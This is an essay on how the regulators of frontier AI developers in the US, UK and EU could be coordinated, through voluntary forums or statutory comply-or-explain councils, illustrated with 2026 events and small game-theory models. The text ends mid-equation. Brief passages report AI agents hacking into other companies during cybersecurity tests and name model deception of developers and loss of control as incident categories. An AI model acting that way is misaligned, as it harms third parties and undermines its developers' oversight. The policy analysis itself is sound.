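# Coordinating the Regulators of Frontier AI Developers Through an Advisory Body

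## Who oversees frontier AI developers and where their powers overlap

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, no single public body oversees everything such a company does. One agency controls exports, another polices deceptive claims, the military decides what it will buy, and a few state offices receive safety reports. Each acts under its own law and sees only part of the company. Proposals for coordinating these bodies range from regular meetings to a new regulator that would replace them. Much of the debate concerns a middle option, a council that can convene, advise and report but cannot give orders.

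American state law has the most exact definitions. California, New York and Illinois have each passed an act on frontier models, and all three use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The European Union sets a lower computing threshold and can also designate smaller models directly, as the think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). A company can therefore be subject to the European rules for the riskiest models but not to the American acts.

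An advisory coordinating body convenes regulators, gives advice and publishes reports, but it has no power to make rules, inspect, fine or give orders. It can be a voluntary forum, which any regulator can stop attending, or a statutory advisory council, with its membership, meetings and reports set by law. The law can also impose a "comply or explain" duty, which requires an agency to follow the council's recommendation or explain its refusal in writing by a deadline. For stronger coordination, a government can name a lead agency to take charge of a matter in which several bodies have powers, while the others keep theirs, or it can move the powers into a single regulator.

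The practical difference between these arrangements is who can settle a disagreement among agencies. Nobody can in a forum or a council, though in a council a dissenting agency may have to defend itself in public. A lead agency can settle the matter at issue. Under a single regulator, at least on paper, there are no other agencies to disagree.

### Three state acts

California acted first, with a law usually called SB 53 that took its final form in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, gives the text. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the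 model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send it summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office cannot fine developers, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties in court, of up to $1 million per violation.

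New York adopted most of these duties and created a small regulator to oversee them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will receive the reports and can write its own rules. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to pay for the office in proportionate shares and to file a statement of their owners and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state.

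Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes the act as modeled in significant part on the other two, with one large addition, a yearly audit by an independent firm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits starting in 2028 and sends incident reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

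These acts are part of a wider agreement about method. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills and the EU's code of practice, and found that all nine center on a written and published safety framework, an assessment of the model's risks, and measures to reduce them. The frameworks differ in which models and harms they cover.

### Who can do what to the same company

The state offices take their place beside federal, British and European bodies that can act on the same developer.

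| Body | What it can do to a frontier developer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Commerce Department | Restricts exports, including foreign nationals' access to a model; its testing center, CAISI, evaluates models before release | CAISI tests by agreement with the company |
| Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Run pre-release reviews under the executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary for developers |
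| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigates and sues over deceptive or unfair practices and anticompetitive conduct | Does not approve models |
| Pentagon | Chooses what the military buys; can designate a supplier a supply chain risk | Reaches the military and those who work with it |
| Attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois | Sue for penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | New York's and Illinois's acts take effect in January 2027 |
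| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | Cannot fine |
| New York office in the Department of Financial Services | Receives reports, writes rules, fines for missing or false disclosure statements | Larger penalties need the Attorney General |
| Illinois emergency management agency | Receives reports and audits, fines for missing or false disclosure statements | Larger penalties need the Attorney General |
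| **United Kingdom** | | |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Investigates and fines over the use of personal data | Personal data only |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Reviews mergers, enforces competition and consumer law | Safety as such lies outside its remit |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Supervises the financial firms that use the models | Reaches most developers only through their customers |
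| Ofcom | Enforces online safety duties | Only services that fall under the Online Safety Act |
| AI Security Institute | Tests models and publishes research | No regulatory powers |
| **European Union** | | |
| AI Office | Demands information, evaluates general-purpose models; the Commission, of which it is part, can fine | Leaves most AI systems built on the models to national authorities |
| Data protection authorities | Investigate, fine, and order a company to stop processing personal data | Personal data only |
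| National market surveillance authorities | Check AI systems on their national market and can order their withdrawal | Duties on general-purpose models belong to the AI Office |

Once all the state acts are in force, three attorneys general could each seek a penalty if a large developer published a materially false claim about the catastrophic risk from its newest model. The FTC could also pursue the claim as a deceptive practice. In Europe, the AI Office and a data protection authority can both take an interest in what went into a model's training data, for different reasons and under different laws.

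Technical knowledge and legal power also tend to belong to different agencies. CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) and the British institute examine models before release, but only with the developer's consent. The ICO and the CMA can compel and fine companies, but they don't specialize in testing models for dangerous capabilities. The European Commission has come closest to combining the two. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and fine their developers. Fines for breaching the duties on general-purpose models are capped at 3 percent of revenue. A CNN report carried by 10News gave the cap as 7 percent, which applies to violations of the AI Act's outright bans.

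### Four failures

The mildest problem that coordination is meant to solve is duplication, where two bodies ask a company for the same thing and it does the work twice. From January 2027, a developer could have to report a single critical safety incident to four offices in three states, on different deadlines. A large developer will also have to disclose its owners to both New York and Illinois, every two years in one state and every year in the other, and pay both states for the administration. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' acts "substantially harmonized" and describes them as a de facto national standard, whereas Wiley treats New York's as one more separate state standard. Both descriptions are accurate because the acts impose largely the same duties but require different paperwork.

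The three legislatures foresaw some of this. Each act lets a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal rule, but even these provisions differ. New York still requires the developer to send the state a copy of every federal report, and Illinois accepts a federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits.

Contradictory demands are more serious, because a company that obeys one body must disobey another. The state acts mostly avoid this, because a developer that meets the shortest deadline and the fullest disclosure duty satisfies all three. California's act, SB 53, also gives way wherever it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. Far more often, two authorities pursue opposed policies without issuing incompatible orders. For example, according to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge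 state AI laws in court, but developers in California must obey SB 53 in the meantime.

Gaps are harms or questions that no body covers. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies during cybersecurity tests, as the CNN report recounts. Of the three state acts, only California's was then in force. Its list of critical safety incidents has four entries:

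- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion meets none of the first three, and meets the fourth only if the model also deceived its developer. On that reading, the two developers may not have had to report anything to the state.

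Information can also stay with one agency, leaving the body with the power to act without the facts. The usual remedy is an information gateway, a legal permission for one regulator to pass confidential material to another. California has one for incident reports, which the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. It does not cover the quarterly summaries of internal risk or mention regulators in other states. New York's gateway covers both kinds of document and allows sharing with any governmental entity. In all three states, sharing is largely discretionary.

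### Washington's interventions in 2026

The federal government provided several test cases within a few months. The earliest began as a contract dispute between the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models, and Anthropic over the models' safety guardrails. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. The designation bars the military and organizations working with it from using Anthropic's products. While the two sides argued in court, 10News reports, White House officials were working with Anthropic on an executive order and on its latest releases, and in June President Trump told Axios that he no longer saw the company as a national security threat.

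This is a contradiction of the looser kind. Nobody ordered Anthropic to do something the Pentagon had forbidden, so the company itself faced no impossible choice, but some of its customers might. The June order directed CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure get access to advanced models for cyber defense, and an operator that also worked with the military could not have accepted Anthropic's. The dispute was public and each side could see what the other was doing, so the episode is not evidence of an information failure, and a forum for sharing information probably would not have changed much. The Pentagon and the White House staff both answer to the president, and short of a court ruling, only he could have made them agree.

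The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was itself an attempt at coordination. It put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly in charge of pre-release reviews. They had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the NSA would decide which models crossed the threshold to become "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing. The order includes the Commerce Department only through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI and which the three bodies must consult.

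According to CSIS, CAISI already had pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order therefore added a second channel to the same companies. This creates a clear risk of duplicated demands, though the published accounts do not describe a developer having to take one model through both channels.

The evidence of a gap is firmer. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, leaving out biological weapons and loss of control, which the state acts treat as catastrophic risks. CAISI may test for these risks if a company agrees, and the state offices can only read what developers send. The order's provision for sharing is also weak. The agencies may pass their assessments to developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for sharing them with the FTC or the state offices that receive incident reports, and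 classification would hinder any informal exchange.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its own powers to send Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's statement in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and warned developers that they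 might now need to check their users' nationality. Commerce withdrew the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026).

Commerce's export control on Anthropic's two best models came closer than any of the year's other interventions to creating a contradictory demand. The June 2 order had given CISA 30 days to widen defenders' access to advanced AI tools, and for 18 of those days no customer could use the two models. The order and the export control did not conflict in law, because the order left every agency's existing authority intact, including authority over exports. There was also no gap in authority, since a department with the necessary power used it. There is little evidence about whether agencies shared information. Anthropic complained that the government had given it no specific details of the security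 concern, but that tells us little about what agencies told each other. The NSA and CAISI may have known all of what Commerce knew or none of it.

OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. The report mentions this only briefly and names no agency, so it is not enough evidence to establish any of the four failures. But because outsiders cannot identify who made the request, other regulators do not know whom to coordinate with. Both OpenAI and Anthropic called the government's moves excessive for the safety problems at issue. Industry complaints about ad hoc intervention preceded a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan.

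By early August the 60 days had run out. A White House official told CNN the voluntary framework was complete, but sources inside the AI companies said the administration had not designated a person or organization in the White House to lead its dealings with them. It was also unclear which body would lead the reviews. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had all been leading the effort, although the order gave Lutnick's department only a consulting role. Companies did not know how the administration would define a frontier model, or whether the reviews would cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

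CNN described a gap in responsibility, in which several officials were using their powers but nobody was accountable for oversight as a whole. Its report is not evidence of duplicated or contradictory reviews, since the administration was still discussing the next steps with industry. The White House did not set up a task force until October. A council of equals might have shortened the confusion by giving the companies a single forum, but the order had already put three bodies in joint charge, and the companies lacked a named lead agency.

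## The case for a voluntary forum of existing regulators

The officials leading the administration's work with AI companies in August 2026 could have set up a forum without a new law. Federal agencies appear to be free to consult one another unless a statute forbids it, according to the law professors Freeman and Rossi in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012).

Speed is a large part of the case for a voluntary forum. Regulators can start meeting within months, whereas a legislature may argue over a new agency for years. Even after it agrees, a law takes time to come into force, which for New York's RAISE Act is nine months.

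Supporters also like that a forum leaves existing regulators in place. The regulators that already deal with AI companies have spent years developing expertise in privacy, mergers or exports, and each can keep using it under its own law. No department has to hand over powers or staff, and there is no gap when the old regulator has stopped work and the new one is still hiring. The regulators also stay legally independent. The forum has no authority to stop a competition authority from investigating a developer that the rest of the government is trying to attract. If the forum turns out to be useless, its members can leave, and the public will have lost little besides the officials' time.

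Freeman and Rossi call a field in which several agencies hold related powers "shared regulatory space". They prefer the phrase to "redundancy" because such agencies rarely do exactly the same job. This arrangement is normal in the United States, where the average law delegates authority to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an article published by Cambridge University Press. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the federal government on procedure, adopted the phrase "shared regulatory space" in a recommendation on coordination.

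Freeman and Rossi argue that overlap between agencies can be useful. Agencies compete to do a job well, one can make up for another's failure, and an industry has to win over several of them instead of one. A merger could lose these benefits without ending disputes between agencies. Arguments over who was responsible for drug trafficking cases continued after Congress combined functions from more than forty agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi conclude that governments should usually coordinate agencies instead of merging them. Biber (2012), responding to their article, saw balance as a permanent problem because any government must keep choosing between combining decisions and splitting them up.

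Their article recommends that the president lead the effort, and some of its best examples are rules that two agencies wrote together and that bind companies, so it doesn't argue for voluntary forums in particular. It also raises the awkward question of what a forum would add, since officials already coordinate a great deal without one. For 25 years, a group of career officials from across the federal government met regularly over lunch to exchange information and work out common approaches. The Cambridge article notes that most interagency policymaking in the United States is voluntary in this sense. A forum should therefore be compared with the lunches and phone calls that happen anyway. It can add a fixed membership, a public record, and a seat for regulators who might otherwise be overlooked.

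### How advice can align agencies

Suppose a developer reports to California that a model's weights have been stolen. New York may have an earlier report about the same company, and CAISI may have tested the model. If the officials meet, they can start by pooling information. Confidentiality rules may prevent them from exchanging documents, but they can often compare what they have asked a company for and what they are worried about. Comparing these also makes it harder for a company to take its case to whichever agency is most sympathetic.

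Freeman and Rossi's best example of pooling is a joint rule for cars written by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The two agencies had worked at arm's length for decades. While writing the rule, they formed common technical teams, pooled their data and examined each other's methods of estimating costs and benefits. The highway agency revised parts of its model in light of EPA research, but both agencies kept their own models. Preparing a binding rule gave them a stronger reason to cooperate than a forum could, but the case shows that agencies can share analysis and remain independent.

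Pooled reports are of little use if agencies count different things, so the next step is to agree on definitions. A forum can recommend one reading of a vague term such as "loss of control", though it can't amend a statute. Two agencies that hear about the same event would then classify it the same way. A forum can also point agencies to good definitions that already exist. The White House, for instance, could have used the threshold for a frontier model that three states already shared.

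With common terms, the members can divide the work in a joint plan that lists the year's projects and who will do each one. If the FTC is already studying how developers describe their safety tests, a state office can wait for the results. Writing the plan also shows which jobs nobody has taken. If CAISI and the state offices had helped plan the reviews under the June executive order, somebody would probably have asked who was testing for biological weapons.

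Developers would benefit most directly from a shared template for requests. The regulators would agree on a core set of questions for a company to answer once, and each regulator would add only what its own law requires. Freeman and Rossi recount that nine federal agencies did something similar for power lines, which had needed approvals from one agency after another. The agencies signed a memorandum of understanding that designated a lead agency and required a single environmental record for all of them, though courts generally cannot enforce such memoranda.

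Repeated contact among the same officials takes longest to have an effect. Freeman and Rossi credit the lunch group's success to its informality and its long life, which gave members a shared memory of earlier problems. Officials who will see the same colleagues next month also have a reason to warn them before sending a developer an order that would disrupt those colleagues' work. Agencies often comment on one another's plans only after the main decisions have been made, but members of a standing forum can raise problems while a plan is still a draft.

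### When a recommendation holds by itself

Whether members follow the forum's advice depends on what each stands to gain. Two small game theory examples with invented numbers illustrate this.

Regulators A and B have each designed an incident form. Each gains 2 points if both use the same form, because it can then compare the other's reports with its own. Each also gains 1 point from using the form it designed. The first number in each cell is A's total, and the second is B's.

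| | B uses A's form | B uses B's form |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's form** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's form** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose a forum recommends A's form. If B expects A to follow the advice, B gets 2 points by following it too and only 1 by keeping its own form. A gets 3 by following and would get nothing by switching. Neither can gain by departing from the recommendation alone, so nobody has to enforce it, even though B would have preferred the opposite recommendation.

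Without advice, the two regulators may never settle on the same form, because each hopes that the other will give way. If they choose independently, in one equilibrium each insists on its own form three-quarters of the time, so their forms match in only three cases out of eight. Each regulator then averages 1.5 points, which is less than it would get by following a recommendation to use the other's form.

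The advice stops working if a regulator values its own form more than it values comparable reports. In the example, this happens once the bonus for using its own form exceeds 2 points. A statute that prescribes what a form must contain can have the same effect. The state offices, for instance, could not all adopt the laxest of their reporting rules, but they could all accept a form that asks for everything any of them requires.

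Sharing sensitive information is a harder problem. Suppose each regulator starts with 2 points, gains 3 if it receives the other's information, and loses 2 if it hands over its own. The loss might represent the risk of a leak, lost credit for a case, or a damaged relationship with a developer. For example, a company might refuse CAISI's next voluntary test if the results of the last one had reached an agency that could sue it.

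| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If regulator B shares, regulator A gets 3 points by sharing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets nothing by sharing and 2 points by withholding. So whatever B does, A does better by withholding, and the same is true for B. Both therefore withhold and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by sharing. A forum can recommend sharing, and both regulators can sincerely agree that it would be better for everyone, but the recommendation doesn't change these payoffs.

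In theory, repeated contact can sustain cooperation. If the two regulators expect to deal with each other indefinitely, each can share for as long as the other does and stop for good if the other cheats once. Sharing then earns 3 points in every round, while cheating earns 5 once and 2 in each later round. Let *d* be the weight that a regulator gives to the next round compared with the present one. This weight falls if officials expect to change jobs or think the forum may close. Sharing is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 2/3.

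However, each regulator has to notice when the other withholds a report, because it cannot punish withholding it never learns about. If withholding is hard to detect, someone has to change the payoffs. In this example, a penalty of more than 2 points for withholding would be enough, but a voluntary forum cannot impose one.

Freeman and Rossi reach much the same conclusion without a formal model. Agencies negotiate non-binding agreements more easily, and carry them out more often, when they see the need for coordination, have the resources for it and are not in serious conflict. Where conflict is high, Freeman and Rossi think agencies will need an outside prompt and perhaps central supervision. A voluntary forum is therefore a promising remedy for duplicated paperwork, which mostly resembles the first game, but a weaker one for information that stays with a single agency.

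### The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain has run a voluntary forum of this kind for six years. The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020 and published a work plan within eight months, on March 10, 2021, Computer Weekly reported. The FCA became a full member that April, according to the DRCF's *Plan of work for 2021 to 2022*. The regulators took these steps without waiting for legislation.

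The DRCF describes itself as a "voluntary forum" and sets out its objectives in terms of reference. Despite proposals to give it a statutory basis, it still depends on its members' agreement, and the four regulators keep all the legal powers. Sarah Cardell, the chief executive of the CMA, chaired the DRCF when it published its plan for 2025/26. The forum also has its own chief executive, Kate Jones, and a team that studies emerging technology.

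From early on, the DRCF has had three goals: to resolve tensions between its members' rules, to work jointly on complex problems, and to build the regulators' skills. The second and third are easier to find in its published output than the first. For 2025/26, the DRCF's *Annual Reports* page lists pooled research, a public event on responsible generative AI, two papers on AI and a new series of discussions with innovators. In April, the DRCF (2026) published its sixth yearly plan, which adds research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a Research Lab to coordinate the members' research agendas.

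This record is good evidence that regulators will keep cooperating voluntarily for years, but much weaker evidence that the forum changes how they treat companies. Research papers and events can improve later decisions, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the CMA or the ICO would have decided differently without them.

The most concrete service was the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that began in April 2024. A business with a new product could put a question to all four regulators at once and get free, informal advice. To qualify, the product had to offer some public or social benefit, and the DRCF particularly wanted cases that fell within the remit of at least two of its members. The aim was to reduce duplication, since a small company would otherwise have had to approach each regulator separately and reconcile their answers.

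The Hub helped a modest number of organizations. It received 30 applications, gave 9 organizations a full response and partly assisted another 11, according to Whittaker's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI*. It also published eight anonymized case studies, which could help companies that never applied. Jones (2025), in *Regulation isn't a roadblock*, credited the Hub with helping 20 early-stage businesses and startups launch their products. That figure equals the total of full and partial responses, so 11 of the 20 got only part of what they had asked for.

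The DRCF's own report of October 2025 found that a cross-agency hub can offer significant value to both innovators and regulators, according to the summary in Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI Digital Hub pilot report* (2025). An independent evaluation is hard to find. Without one, nobody can say how many of the 20 businesses would have managed by using a lawyer and emailing the four regulators separately, or whether the advice saved more time than it took the regulators to give.

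The pilot was also meant to inform a decision about a permanent advice service. The DRCF followed it in October 2025 with the Thematic Innovation Hub, which is meant to connect industry and regulators. The hub takes one theme at a time, beginning with agentic AI, meaning systems of AI agents that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence. It is designed more to help regulators understand a technology early than to answer a particular company's question.

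### The forum's paper on agentic AI

The new hub's first theme led to the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 31, 2026). The forum asked industry, academics and civil society for their views, and held workshops for experts from the four regulators. In one workshop, the experts considered four futures, in which agents were either more or less capable and either widely used or rare. For each future, they looked for places where the regulators' powers could reinforce one another or might clash. According to the theory, regulators should pool information in this way.

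Its main example is a retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and gives refunds. The ICO would be interested in the personal data the assistant uses, and the FCA in any credit or insurance it recommends. Ofcom might have to treat the assistant as a search service if it searched other shops' websites. The CMA could examine whether it denied customers refunds they were owed or colluded with competitors on price. The example gives retailers an overview of their obligations that no single regulator would have been likely to produce.

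Much less of the paper concerns developers. The DRCF suggests that companies that provide the underlying models could build in tools for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown, but doesn't propose requiring them. Some of those it consulted asked regulators to consider the responsibilities of companies that develop models and agents, including any responsibility for fraud. The paper also mentions the CMA's earlier work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers sell to other firms, and its power to impose special rules on technology companies with entrenched market power. Most of the rest concerns firms that use AI and the consumers who deal with them.

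The choice follows from the forum's membership, because the forum limits itself to risks that its four members have a mandate to address, and none of them is responsible for catastrophic risk from a model. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, isn't a member. The paper also described the most autonomous agents as "still largely theoretical", which looked dated by the summer, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

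The paper also does not complete the steps by which advice is supposed to align agencies. The four regulators share research, plan work together and meet often. But according to a footnote, they did not set out to agree on a common definition of agentic AI, and they propose no shared template for requests to developers. The paper also states that it should not be taken as an indication of any member's policy. These limits are reasonable for a study of the future, and the members may coordinate more closely in private. But the forum has not publicly made the recommendations that would be easiest to follow, judging by the first payoff table.

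The DRCF has also been candid about the limits of its members' laws. In the paper, all four regulators agree that AI agents remain subject to existing British rules. Two weeks later, the DRCF published a blog post about what it had heard from firms. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarized the post as saying that the technology was moving faster than existing oversight, and that firms wanted cross-regulator coordination and rules that depended on how autonomous a system was. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* likewise described gaps that sector-based regulation was not designed to fill.

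These positions are compatible. Data protection law can apply to an agent without making clear which company is responsible when agents from different suppliers fail together. The four regulators can reduce that uncertainty by publishing a joint interpretation of their existing laws. But if the law gives none of them power over the company that caused the failure, cooperating won't give them that power.

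### A central function inside the government

The British government has added a second layer of coordination that could, in principle, reveal such gaps. Its 2023 white paper on AI left regulation to the existing regulators, who were to apply five common principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own fields. Because nobody would be looking at the whole, the government planned a central function to monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps between regulators and assess whether the arrangement was working.

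In February 2024 the government reported that it had begun building this team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It planned a steering committee of officials and regulators, offered £10 million to improve regulators' technical skills, and asked some of them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. The government coordinated regulators by request. The five principles had no statutory force, and the central function had no power to overrule a regulator.

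It nevertheless has two advantages over the DRCF. It can deal with regulators of medicine, energy or transport as well as the four digital ones, and it belongs to a department whose ministers can propose a new law if they find a gap. But it is less independent than the regulators are. They may find it harder to ignore a request from a ministry that also promotes the AI industry than one from a fellow regulator, and they may trust it less.

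### The state attorneys general's task force

In November 2025, two US state attorneys general, Democrat Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Republican Derek Brown of Utah, launched a national forum, an AI Task Force formed "in partnership with leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Microsoft", according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025). The Attorney General Alliance, a bipartisan nonprofit in which attorneys general discuss policy and enforcement, is also a partner, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025).

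The task force's members will identify new problems with the help of experts and law enforcement, develop "basic safeguards" for AI developers, and maintain a "standing forum" (quoted in Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*) for following the technology. The safeguards are meant to reduce harm "especially to children", so the emphasis is not on weapons or loss of control. But unlike most of the DRCF's work, the task force's work is aimed directly at the companies that develop AI. Neither founder comes from one of the three states with frontier acts, but the task force could be a natural place for those states' attorneys general to compare cases.

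Doing so would be difficult with the developers present. Microsoft said it was "proud to join", according to PYMNTS, a business news site, and OpenAI also voiced support. Public criticism or defense of the two companies' role is hard to find, but attorneys general who may have to sue OpenAI obviously can't discuss their evidence or doubts candidly in front of it. The companies could also steer the "basic safeguards" toward practices they already follow, which would make compliance cheap for them and might leave out the measures they most dislike.

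There are reasonable arguments for including the companies in the task force. Most state attorneys general have few staff who understand how developers build and test models, and the companies have that expertise. The task force also cannot bind anyone, so each attorney general remains free to reject the safeguards, demand more or go to court. These arguments justify asking the companies for evidence, and perhaps for comments on a draft, but not including them when the attorneys general compare investigations. A forum can easily hold those meetings separately.

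## The case for a statutory advisory council that agencies must answer

Members of a voluntary forum are not obliged to hold such meetings, or to keep meeting at all. A statute can fix who belongs to a council, how often it meets and who must reply to its advice, while leaving every enforcement power with the agencies that already have it. Whether such a statute is worth passing depends largely on what happens to a voluntary forum when cooperation requires its members to give something up.

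### Why a voluntary forum might fade

The UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee examined the DRCF about a year and a half after it was set up. In the committee's report, *Digital regulation* (2021), witnesses warned that regulators might not make long-term commitments through a voluntary body, and that the body could disappear with little notice. The individual regulators employed the DRCF's staff because it had no employment structure of its own. A regulator that needed to save money could therefore recall its people without anyone formally deciding to close the forum.

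Disagreement could weaken a forum in a less visible way. The committee's report gives the example of encryption, which regulators may want to encourage to protect privacy and to limit to protect children. Stephen Almond, a director at the ICO, told the committee that the DRCF had no process for overruling one of its members. Members who disagree can publish what they agree on and leave the rest out of the next work plan. The forum would survive but deal mainly with subjects on which nobody has much to lose.

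Witnesses also criticized letting a forum choose its own members. Andrew Murray, a professor at the London School of Economics, objected to leaving the job to a "small, self-selecting group". He pointed out that the DRCF was planning work on children's rights without a seat for the Children's Commissioner. A law on frontier AI could avoid a similar mistake by naming the AI Security Institute as a member of the council.

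The regulators accepted part of this criticism. The DRCF's three founders acknowledged "potential limitations of a voluntary approach" in April 2021, according to a briefing by the House of Lords Library (2022), and suggested that the government give them legal duties to consult and cooperate. But the DRCF opposed an overarching regulator, telling the Lords committee that it would create more points to coordinate and might duplicate scarce resources.

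The DRCF's survival is good evidence against the prediction of sudden closure. It is weaker evidence that the members haven't gradually begun to avoid difficult subjects, because outsiders can't see which disagreements they kept off the agenda.

A statute also gives a council only limited protection against tight budgets. Holmes (2026), a Conservative peer who wants a statutory AI Authority, notes that Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, a statutory body, has had a frozen budget for over a decade. A law can keep a council in existence, but the council still needs funding for its staff every year.

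### How comply or explain works

The most useful thing a law can add is probably a duty for agencies to answer the council. Company governance has a similar rule called "comply or explain", under which listed companies follow a code or tell shareholders why they haven't. Financial councils in the United States and Europe apply versions of it to public authorities. For regulators of frontier AI, it could work as follows.

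The council addresses each recommendation to a named agency, because if it addressed regulators in general, each could assume that another would respond. The law gives the agency a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to follow the recommendation and report what it has done, or to explain in writing why it won't. The agency can also accept part of the recommendation and explain why it rejects the rest. The head of the agency signs the reply, which makes it harder to leave the matter to a junior official. The council then publishes the recommendation and the reply together. If the agency doesn't reply in time, the council publishes that fact.

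Suppose a council had existed in the summer of 2026 and had recommended that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA extend their pre-release reviews from cyber capabilities to biological weapons. If the three bodies had replied that they lacked the authority, the president or Congress could have considered granting it. If they had said they lacked biologists, Congress could have considered a larger budget. If they had said CAISI was already doing the tests, the council could have asked CAISI. If they had said the risk was too small to justify the work, outside scientists could have disputed their reasoning. When officials have no duty to reply, they can leave the gap open without explaining why.

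Publication matters because the council itself has no power to act on a bad answer. Legislators can question the head of the agency or change its budget, and journalists and researchers can compare the answer with the agency's other statements. A written refusal also stays on the record, so an official who declines to test for a risk has to consider how the explanation will look if that risk later causes an accident.

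Publishing the council's recommendations has two drawbacks. A recommendation about weak security at a developer could help an attacker, so the law would need to allow a confidential version for legislators and a shorter one for the public. Agencies may also lobby the council to soften a recommendation before anyone outside sees it. If the members vote on advice addressed to their own agencies, they may adopt only what every agency has already agreed to do.

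A duty to explain would also change the earlier example of two regulators deciding whether to share information. Suppose a regulator that refuses to share loses *c* points because it has to write and defend an explanation. If the two deal with each other only once, *c* would have to exceed 2 to induce sharing, so mild embarrassment would not be enough.

Repeated dealings give a different result. Sharing earns 3 points in every round. A regulator that stops sharing earns 5 − *c* once, and then 2 − *c* in each later round, when both withhold and both have to explain themselves. With *d* again as the weight of the next round, sharing is at least as good as withholding when

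3/(1 − *d*) ≥ (5 − *c*) + *d*(2 − *c*)/(1 − *d*),

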